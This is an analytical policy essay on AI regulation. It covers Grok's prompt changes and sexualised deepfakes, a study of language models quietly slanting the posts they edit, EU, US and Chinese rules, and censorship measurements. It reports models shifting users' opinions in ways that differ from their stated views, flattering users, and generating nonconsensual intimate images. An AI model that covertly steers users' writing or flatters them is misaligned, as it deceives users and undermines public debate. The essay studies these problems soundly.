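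On 20 November 2025, two days after the last update to the public file, users noticed that Grok was praising Musk absurdly, for example ranking him above the basketball player LeBron James for fitness. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick the model, and many of the replies disappeared. xAI may have edited the prompt to fix this, and may have edited it again during the scandal over Grok's sexualised images that winter, but the public file contains no record of either change.

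### What a slant too small to notice can do

People noticed the three changes of 2025 because the replies were bizarre. A milder slant could go unnoticed for much longer. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when AI rewrites or explains people's social media posts.

Researchers asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on 13 disputed topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy, and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. Software then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models still pushed the posts in particular directions, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. The opinions the models gave when asked directly only partly predicted these shifts. They expressed positive opinions of atheism, for example, but made people's posts less favourable to it, so asking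 a chatbot for its opinions could fail to reveal how it changes what people write.

The researchers then used a mathematical model of how opinions spread. In each round, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of their starting view and the views their contacts seem to hold. The AI relays opinions between contacts and shifts each one part of the way towards a fixed point. Because it does this every round, it acts like an extra contact whom everyone hears from and who never changes their mind.

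The effect depends on how stubborn people are. Suppose the average opinion is 0.50 and the AI pulls each post a tenth of the way towards 0.70. Editing everyone's post once would move the average by 0.02. In the simplest version of the model, the final shift is this first nudge multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)),

where λ is the weight people give their own starting view and m is the share of each opinion that the AI leaves alone, here 0.9. If people give their starting view a weight of only 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.7 and the average settles near 0.59. If they give it a weight of 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.9, so the final shift is slightly smaller than the first nudge.

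Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the slants they had measured in one of the models. When 60 percent of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial nudge, the largest result across many settings. Nobody has measured such an effect on real people, whose opinions also respond to news, friends and events outside the platform.

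In the last part of the study, the researchers audited X's "Explain this post" button, which uses Grok to add context to other people's posts. xAI had published the button's prompt, so they could run it themselves through the company's paid service. They had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, with three claims per explanation, for a total of 1,170 claims. A second AI model judged which side each claim supported.

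Grok's claims supported pro-choice posts 35 percent of the time and pro-life posts more than half the time. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38. The researchers then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the gap came from a guideline that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is slang for unafraid of disapproval). Without it, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

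The guideline does not mention abortion, so it may also have slanted explanations of other subjects, but the researchers tested only one topic, using posts from 2016. Their result also depends on X having used the published prompt. Even so, publication of the prompt let them trace the slant to a particular line, whereas with access only to the button they could only have measured it.

### Whether European law covers a subtle slant

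Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that slants like these are "problematic" but still legal in the European Union. The AI Act requires developers to document how they train and test their models, but it is unclear whether they must check for slanted editing. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce "systemic risks" such as illegal content and disinformation, but a mild slant would probably not qualify. The Act's strict rules on influencing elections apply to systems intended for that purpose, so they do not cover a button that explains posts.

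The Digital Services Act seems a better fit, because it requires the largest platforms to assess risks to public debate and elections. But Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count biased editing as such a risk without evidence that it changes what people think or how they vote. A simulation does not supply that evidence, though the Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from large platforms, which could help them find out whether the editing has these effects. Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that European authorities will enforce the law against companies that openly resist it.

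### Quick repairs and public records

It is useful for companies to be able to change a chatbot quickly. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit reduced the harm while engineers prepared the full rollback, and a compulsory notice period would have left people with the worse version for longer. Companies also have a legitimate interest in editorial freedom. A newspaper can move to the right or left without permission, and some people want a chatbot that is less cautious than its rivals. If a regulator had to approve each system prompt in advance, a government could use that power to control what chatbots say about it.

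These are arguments against making companies wait for permission, but they do not justify secrecy, because a company can publish a new prompt as soon as it starts using it. If xAI had done so on 14 May, people could have read the instruction about South Africa immediately, without relying on Grok's version of it. Publication would also have helped in 2024, when Google's image generator produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers because of a line in its prompt about varying ethnicity. The same prompt instructed the model not to reveal its guidelines.

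Anthropic already runs a public archive of this kind, which goes back to July 2024. Willison turned it into a version history to see what changed between the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The Future of Life Institute notes that the archive does not apply to businesses that build on Claude directly, and that in 2025 it left out the instructions for Claude's tools. A better log would automatically record all the standing text that reaches the model, including instructions that other software adds, since that was how the old lines returned to Grok in July.

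Some secrecy would still be reasonable, since a prompt or behaviour document might list weapon-making techniques that the model must not discuss. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies black out such passages, explain why, and have outside experts confirm that the passages contain nothing else. Competitors might copy a well-written prompt, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can tolerate this.

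Changes in training need a different kind of record. A company could state which data and reward signals it changed, publish its test results, and keep the old version available for a few months so outsiders could compare the two. It could also let independent testers try a major update before release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a week of testing for each would have taken about five weeks in total. Outside testers might have missed the flattery too, but they would have had less reason to put good user ratings ahead of an expert's doubts.

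A public record matters most for changes that nobody notices at first. The best-documented case of 2026 is Grokipedia, which had gone more than three months without updates before DiResta and Robertson made this public.

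## Grok's sexualised images and the European rules for AI content

European law probably allows the mild slant that researchers found in Grok's explanations of posts. The law is much clearer about sexual images of real people made without their consent, which Grok produced in huge numbers in the winter of 2025–26. The European Commission and Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, both opened investigations in January 2026. By early December neither had made a finding or imposed a fine over the images.

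### How the images came about

Grok can alter photographs as well as write text. On X, a user could reply to somebody's picture with a request, and the Grok account would post the altered version publicly. By May 2025, some people were using this to undress women in photographs. In late December it became a trend on X, aimed mostly at women and girls.

LexisNexis (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Both figures are estimates, and not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material.

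Vergnolle blames weak safeguards. She cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. In her view, the company removed safeguards or never built them because it wanted speed, an edgy image and a higher market value.

On 9 January 2026 X limited image replies from the Grok account to paying subscribers, but everyone could still use X's editing button and Grok's separate website and app. On 14 January xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to show real people in revealing clothing. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images even when the user said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By 19 March only subscribers could use the image generator on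 the website and app. Charging for a tool may make its users easier to identify, but it does not prevent misuse, and people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June.

### The claim that users are responsible

X responded that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Users bear responsibility here, and more clearly than in most of the cases about false statements. Someone who asks for a sexual picture of a classmate knows what they are doing, whereas Jake Moffatt did not know that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong. In the UK, sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal, whether or not AI had made it. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such an image or ask for one (Ofcom, 2026).

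Comparing Grok's images to user uploads leaves out xAI's role. X only stores and displays an image that a user uploads, whereas xAI's model made these images and the Grok account published them.

Prosecuting users is also slow. Irish police had opened 244 investigations by early March, about half of them into child abuse material, a very small number compared with the estimated three million images worldwide. X and xAI could change the tool for every user at once, and did so twice within a week in January.

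### The European Commission's case against X

The Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies Articles 34 and 35 as the basis. These articles apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, their providers must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. Under Article 35, providers must take reasonable and effective measures against those risks.

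A platform must also assess a new function before launching it if the function is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X submitted a report of this assessment before it added Grok's functions. A missing report may be the easiest breach to prove, because the Commission would not have to examine any individual image. The host privilege would not help X, since the risk duties apply even to a platform that is not liable for what its users post.

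Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. X could argue that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle's conclusion is convincing for the Grok account, which publishes on X, but less obviously right for Grok's own website. If a platform could omit an AI tool because a sister company makes it, its risk reports would miss some of the newest and least tested functions.

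The Grok case is not late by the Commission's usual timetable. The Commission normally issues preliminary findings, lets the company reply, and then decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 but did not reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some of those advertisements contained AI-generated impersonations of public figures. The preliminary findings were that Meta had assessed risks poorly and taken weak countermeasures. The same duties are at issue in the Grok case, although Meta's reports had at least identified the risk of scams.

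The Commission's only fine against X, €120 million in late 2025, was for breaches of the DSA's transparency rules, not over Grok. The US government has announced that it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for ending those breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

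Vergnolle considers the Grok case decisive for the DSA. If the Commission cannot secure consequences for content that is so plainly illegal, she doubts that it will do so for disinformation or addictive design. Failure would indeed be a very bad sign, but success would show little about whether the Commission can act against disinformation, because people disagree much more about what counts as disinformation.

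### What Ofcom can and cannot investigate

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. The main questions are whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, updated that assessment before making significant changes, took appropriate steps to keep people from seeing such content, and removed it swiftly (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to delete. In February it announced a test of X and Grok using accounts and devices it controls, so its evidence need not come only from the company (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

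Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on 14 October the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It was still gathering evidence on illegal content and had not issued a provisional notice, the step before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

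Ofcom's powers over xAI are much weaker. The Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is partly covered, the Act generally applies to images it makes without a web search only if they are pornographic or users can share them on the service. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, only whether xAI used proper age checks for pornography. It could investigate an illegal image if Grok posted it on X, but not if Grok made the same image privately in the app.

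The process is also slow for an emergency. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested that Parliament consider letting the regulator order a service to take interim action in urgent cases. At present, Ofcom has to ask a court to restrict a service, for example by having internet providers block it. An interim power would have suited early January, when more images appeared every day. But it would also let a regulator switch off lawful functions before proving a breach, so it would need a short time limit and a quick appeal.

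Data protection law applies more directly to the model's maker, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office is investigating how xAI developed Grok and how both xAI and X used it. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. French prosecutors added sexual deepfakes to an existing criminal investigation and searched X's Paris offices in February. They summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend.

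| Law | Whom it addresses in this case | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | X, as a platform | Commission case open, no finding |
| UK Online Safety Act | X, as a platform | Ofcom case open, no provisional notice |
| UK data protection law | X and xAI | Investigation opened in February |
| UK criminal law on intimate images | The user | Creating or requesting them illegal since 6 February |
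| EU AI Act, new ban | The system's maker, and businesses that misuse it | In force since 2 December |

### The new ban in the AI Act

The last row of the table comes from a change the EU made to the AI Act after the scandal. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The regulation also postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems by up to 16 months.

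The AI Act ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the law if it designs a system to produce such material. It also breaks the law if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Those measures must account for foreseeable misuse and correct any misuse that people observe or report. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material.

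This answers most of X's argument about users. A provider cannot defend a poorly protected system by showing that each user chose to abuse it, because the safeguards are meant to prevent foreseeable abuse. A complaint also matters more than it did for the publishers in Munich or for Robby Starbuck, because the provider must be able to correct reported misuse. The AI Act does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers, so they are largely outside the ban and national criminal law has to deal with them.

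The ban may still miss many of Grok's images. It applies only to images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and does not cover an edit that leaves the exposure of intimate parts unchanged. Many users asked Grok to show people in swimwear or underwear. Courts will have to decide how far "intimate parts" extends to partly covered bodies, and some humiliating pictures may well remain lawful under the AI Act.

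The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the maximum is lower for small companies. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcement in Grok's case. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large platforms. The ban does not apply to images that Grok made before 2 December.

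Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced those it had. The DSA was probably enough for Grok on X. But neither the DSA's risk duties, as the Commission is applying them, nor the UK Act clearly covered image creation in Grok's own app, so the new ban fills a gap. The ban will do little if the AI Office takes as long over its first case as the Commission took over Meta's.

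### Marking and disclosure under Article 50

Most AI content is lawful, and the AI Act mainly requires openness about where such content comes from. Article 50 divides this duty between providers and deployers.

Providers must make sure that a chatbot tells people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. For an image, the mark can be data stored in the file or a pattern in the pixels. For text, it can be a pattern of word choices that readers don't notice but a detector can measure. Copying text removes information stored in the file, rewriting weakens a pattern of word choices, and a short reply may contain too few words for a reliable result. The law therefore requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Software that only helps with standard editing, or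 does not substantially change what the user wrote, is exempt from the marking requirement.

Deployers have to tell people when content is a deepfake, meaning an AI-made or altered image, audio or video that could pass as real. They also have to tell people when AI wrote a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

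These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output. The European Parliament had earlier proposed a deadline of 2 November, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

### An AI-written article on a news site

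Suppose a small news site in Belgium rents a language model and has it write an article about a plan to close a hospital ward. The model's developer is the provider, so it must add a machine-readable mark showing that the text is AI-generated. The news site is the deployer, and because the closure is clearly a matter of public interest, it has to consider whether the article needs a label telling readers that AI wrote it.

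If the site's software publishes the article automatically, the site must tell readers about the AI. It doesn't have to if an editor reads the draft, checks the figures with the hospital and approves it, and the publisher accepts editorial responsibility. A freelancer's check is not enough if no one takes responsibility for the publication, and neither is a publisher's name at the foot of the page if nobody has reviewed the text.

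The exemption covers only text. If the site illustrates the article with a realistic AI-made picture of the ward, it has to label the picture even though an editor approved it.

Article 50 does not say how thorough the review must be, so it is hard to say whether the exemption covers an editor who approves 200 articles a day and spends ten seconds on each. A regulator could fairly expect the reviewer to have had the time and information to catch a serious mistake. Otherwise, sites that pretend to edit would avoid both the label and most of the work of checking. Keeping a record of who approved each article and what they changed would help an honest publisher prove its case.

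A false or missing label can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a site with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000.

The idea behind the exemption is sound. When a publisher takes responsibility for an article, anyone it harms knows whom to sue, and it matters less whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft. If the article falsely accuses the hospital's director of taking bribes, the director can sue the publisher under national law whether or not the site used AI. Article 50 neither creates nor removes that claim. Some readers would still like to know about the AI, for instance because models make different kinds of mistakes from reporters, and the exemption lets publishers withhold that information.

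Grokipedia probably cannot use the exemption from the duty to disclose, because it has no human editors. xAI might argue that its automated checks are a form of "editorial control", but if a court accepted this, very little of the duty would remain.

### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

Article 50 also provides no compensation, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does for some injuries. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or remotely. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

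Liability is strict, but injured people must still prove a defect, damage, and a link between them. The directive would make this easier for claimants who cannot see the company's records. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

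Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The directive generally removes this defence if the defect came from software, or the lack of a safety update, that was still under the manufacturer's control. A product that an update substantially changes can also count as a new product, so a chatbot launched in September 2026 would start under the old law but could come under the new one after a major change in January 2027.

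Companies cannot use their terms of service to exclude this liability to injured people, or reduce it because a third party also contributed to the harm. A developer could still argue that its system was not defective, but if a defect in the system injured someone, the developer could not pay less because a user had misused it.

The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, so neither the bank's customer nor the brother could use it. Harm to reputation and breaches of privacy do not count by themselves either. A woman whose image Grok altered would have to show that the image caused something like a diagnosed depressive illness.

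A claim over a chatbot's words faces another obstacle, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Chatbot developers can use this ruling much as American developers use the rulings on books. Claimants can again reply that the fault lies in the software's design, though that argument suits a case like the Raines' better than a case about one wrong sentence on medicine.

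Claimants still depend on national law for other kinds of loss. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Labels and the truth of what they label

Critics object that a label shows only that a machine wrote something. The Belgian site could publish an unreviewed article in which every figure about the hospital was wrong and still satisfy Article 50 by labelling it clearly. Google's overviews about Verlagshaus24 would have been just as false with a machine-readable mark. X's "Explain this post" button openly uses Grok, but readers could not tell from this that a line in its prompt tilted explanations of posts on abortion.

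A label is also a crude guide to reliability. A careful AI summary of a court judgment has to carry the same label as an AI-written story about an invented scandal, while propaganda written by a person carries none. If labels appear on most of what people read, many will stop noticing them. Labels can still help researchers measure how much AI text is circulating and help developers keep it out of their training data.

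The usual reply is that regulating truth would be worse. Officials would have to decide which statements were correct, including statements about their own government. On political violence, for instance, a regulator would have to choose which count to use, and the choice would favour one side. Companies that feared a fine would block lawful answers as well as false ones. These are strong reasons against having a regulator enforce a general duty of accuracy or neutrality, and the EU was right not to put such a duty in Article 50.

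They are much weaker against a duty to correct particular damaging falsehoods. Courts already decide whether a statement about a named person or company is true, after an injured party complains and both sides produce evidence. The Munich court did so without telling Google what to say about publishers in general. A slant is harder to correct because no court can establish the neutral explanation of a post about abortion. Publishing the button's prompt at least lets outsiders judge it for slant, but Article 50 does not require publication, so X can comply while keeping the next version of the prompt secret.

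## Government rules on what AI may say in the United States and China

The United States and China both have rules on political slant in AI output, which European law mostly leaves unregulated. Since July 2025 the US government has required the language models it buys to be politically neutral, and since 2023 China has required public chatbots to respect the ruling party's political line. Both sets of rules give the government power over the answers a company's chatbot gives, and the government has its own interest in what chatbots say about it.

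### The two principles of the American order

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that binds federal agencies, not AI companies. It allows agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles.

The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

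The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. This was a real fault, much like the one that led Google's AI to produce images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. But the order defines DEI very broadly. Its definition covers not only the suppression of facts about race or sex but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that fairly summarised the research on unconscious bias would satisfy the first principle, yet an official could accuse it of breaking the second.

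The principles agree when a user asks whether the left or the right has been more violent, because a good answer explains that the result depends on what one counts. They conflict when the evidence clearly favours one party's position, since a truthful answer may look partisan to the other party.

### How the principles became contract terms

The White House budget office, OMB, turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) covers every language model an agency buys, including those built into other products. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI".

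| Agencies must ask every vendor for | Agencies may also ask for |
|---|---|
| The policy on acceptable uses | System prompts, especially on disputed questions |
| A "card" summarising the model's training, risks or test scores | The types of output that filters block |
| Guides for users | Results and methods of bias tests, such as matched pairs of political questions |
| A way to report outputs that break the principles | Training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy foreign governments |

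Agencies should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They should make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing its model. New contracts needed these terms immediately, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Existing contracts have to change only where practicable, or before an agency extends them. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

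*Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that this framework treats system prompts as optional disclosures and does not clearly require anyone to evaluate how a model performs. An agency could therefore approve a model based on its card without seeing a system prompt line like the one that tilted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, published a first draft of its standard clause in early 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles, and it restored the reference to DEI. GSA could have run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" without disclosing its questions or methods. The draft would also have barred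 models from refusing government requests because of the company's own policies.

Contractors objected to this and to a revised draft in June. An industry coalition argued that companies offering somebody else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The data company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything another firm's model does. The bank in the earlier example is in the same position.

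*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA softened the final clause, mostly dropping the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and removing the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. If the government ends a contract because of a breach, the contractor owes at most 25 percent of the affected order's value for removing the model.

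The final clause softened the standard that companies must meet but gave officials more discretion over whom to punish. GSA kept its right to test for bias, unsolicited ideological content and any "other factors determined by the Government", and widened its power to suspend a model. The June draft allowed suspension until the contractor had dealt with the problem, whereas the final clause allows it "at any time".

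The clause requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. OpenAI gave its users no such notice before the April 2025 update that made its model more flattering. But the clause does not give the public a copy of the contractor's notice.

GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets an agency use new purchasing terms before it has completed formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). A day later, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that they must comply with the White House's directives. It provided templates for questioning vendors and writing the principles into contracts, which officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance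 on AI procurements*). A company selling the same model to both agencies may therefore face the order's full language at the Pentagon and a much milder version at GSA.

Enforcement looked weak in the first months. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves, that complaints about biased answers usually go to the vendor, and that most leading developers already had contracts when the guidance appeared. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation had told OMB that Grok broke the order, citing its claims about "white genocide" and its use of Holocaust denial talking points. Grok still stayed on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. A senior White House official told senators that the consequences for selling an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found in March that the administration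 had imposed none.

Hickok is a party to that dispute. The Pentagon's version of Grok may behave differently from the one on X, and outsiders cannot check this because the government does not publish test results for the models it uses.

### Whether the order curbs bias or creates pressure

The best argument for the order is that officials should know about any slant in the tools they use. Agencies already use language models to summarise reports and support reviews of clinical trials. The experiment in which 62 practical finance questions shifted a model's politics suggests that a buyer could easily miss such a change. Matched pairs of political questions are a sensible way to look for one. A government is also entitled to choose what it buys. The order works partly as a disclosure rule, because it permits judgments that users can readily see. A company could sell an opinionated model if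 it showed its instructions.

Critics object that someone who works for the president decides what counts as bias. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that "political bias" and "truthfulness" are so open to dispute that the approach turns federal contracts into a tool for disciplining developers whose models engage with social identity in a progressive way. The order gives critics some support by naming only one side's ideology. Trump also gave them some at the signing, when he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself, however, states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market.

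A vendor that cannot see the test questions and can lose access at any time has a reason to guess what officials want to hear. If it responds by retraining the model it also sells to everyone else, the public gets the government's preferences too. The vendor could limit this effect by writing a separate system prompt for government customers. This argument is based on the incentives the rules create, not on a documented case of a company changing its public chatbot to please the government. Comparing how the public and government versions answer the same political questions would provide better evidence, but only the company and the government have access to both.

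The US Constitution limits this pressure. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not use a funding condition to dictate what organisations say outside the programme it pays for. An agency can ask for a neutral tool for its own use, but it would find it much harder to justify requiring the public version of ChatGPT to be neutral too.

Recent litigation suggests that this protection is real but slow and uncertain. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which kept its products out of government projects. EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Anthropic in court, reports in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that a federal judge found the label was unlawful retaliation for protected speech. But a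 divided appeals panel in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

That dispute was about uses of the model, not its political answers, and the judge left open whether a company's limits on use are themselves protected speech. Even so, a vendor following the case would have learned that it can sue the government but may lose government business long before the courts agree on an answer.

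### China's duties for chatbot providers

China regulates AI providers directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company or university develops without offering them to the public.

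China's measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Their systems must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms national security or undermines national unity. Other duties, such as those against discrimination, obscenity and violations of privacy or reputation, resemble European rules. The measures also prohibit false and harmful information.

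China's measures treat the provider as the producer of what its system generates. The Munich court reached a similar conclusion about Google, but two publishers harmed by the statements had brought that case, and Google could argue that the statements were true. In China, the provider's duty is mainly to the state. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, fix the cause (for example, by further training) and report the matter to the authorities. It must also give users a way to complain.

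A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the CAC. These rules cover most public chatbots. In practice, filing works much like a licence. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with politically sensitive questions before release. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had listed 346 services that had completed the process.

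In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a document setting out what providers must test. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

| What the provider tests | Threshold in the 2024 document |
|---|---|
| Keyword list for finding forbidden content | At least 10,000 entries |
| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000, covering 31 types of risk |
| Acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 | At least 90 percent |
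| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95 percent |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | No more than 5 percent |

The final row is important because the questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid the whole subject, because the chatbot has to discuss it acceptably. Users can see when a chatbot refuses to answer, but an answer that leaves out an event gives them no sign that anything is missing.

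### Measuring censorship in Chinese models

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured the effect in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They repeatedly asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while the American models refused less than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

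The gap remained when the researchers asked their questions in English. This suggests that the answers reflect deliberate choices by companies as well as training on the censored Chinese internet. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

A high refusal rate does not by itself prove censorship, because a cautious model may refuse many kinds of question. To separate caution from censorship, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gives four Chinese and four American models 58 pairs of harmful requests. Each pair contains one political and one non-political request, and the two sets of requests are matched for severity. If Chinese developers were merely more cautious, their models would refuse more of both kinds. Censorship would produce an additional gap on the political requests. Because one unusual model could distort the results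 in a sample of eight, the study also checks how often the gap would be as large if the "Chinese" and "American" labels were shuffled. There are 70 ways to assign the labels, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance about once in 70 times.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) instead rewrites political requests to remove their political content. If a model then answers more of them, the original refusals were more likely due to politics than to safety. Neither method detects fluent answers that omit important facts. To find those omissions, somebody has to read the answers and compare them with reliable sources.

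Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights. A business in Belgium that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers does not get the separate filters in DeepSeek's app, which sometimes deletes an answer after starting to display it. The business can also write its own system prompt, but everything the model learned in training still comes with the weights.

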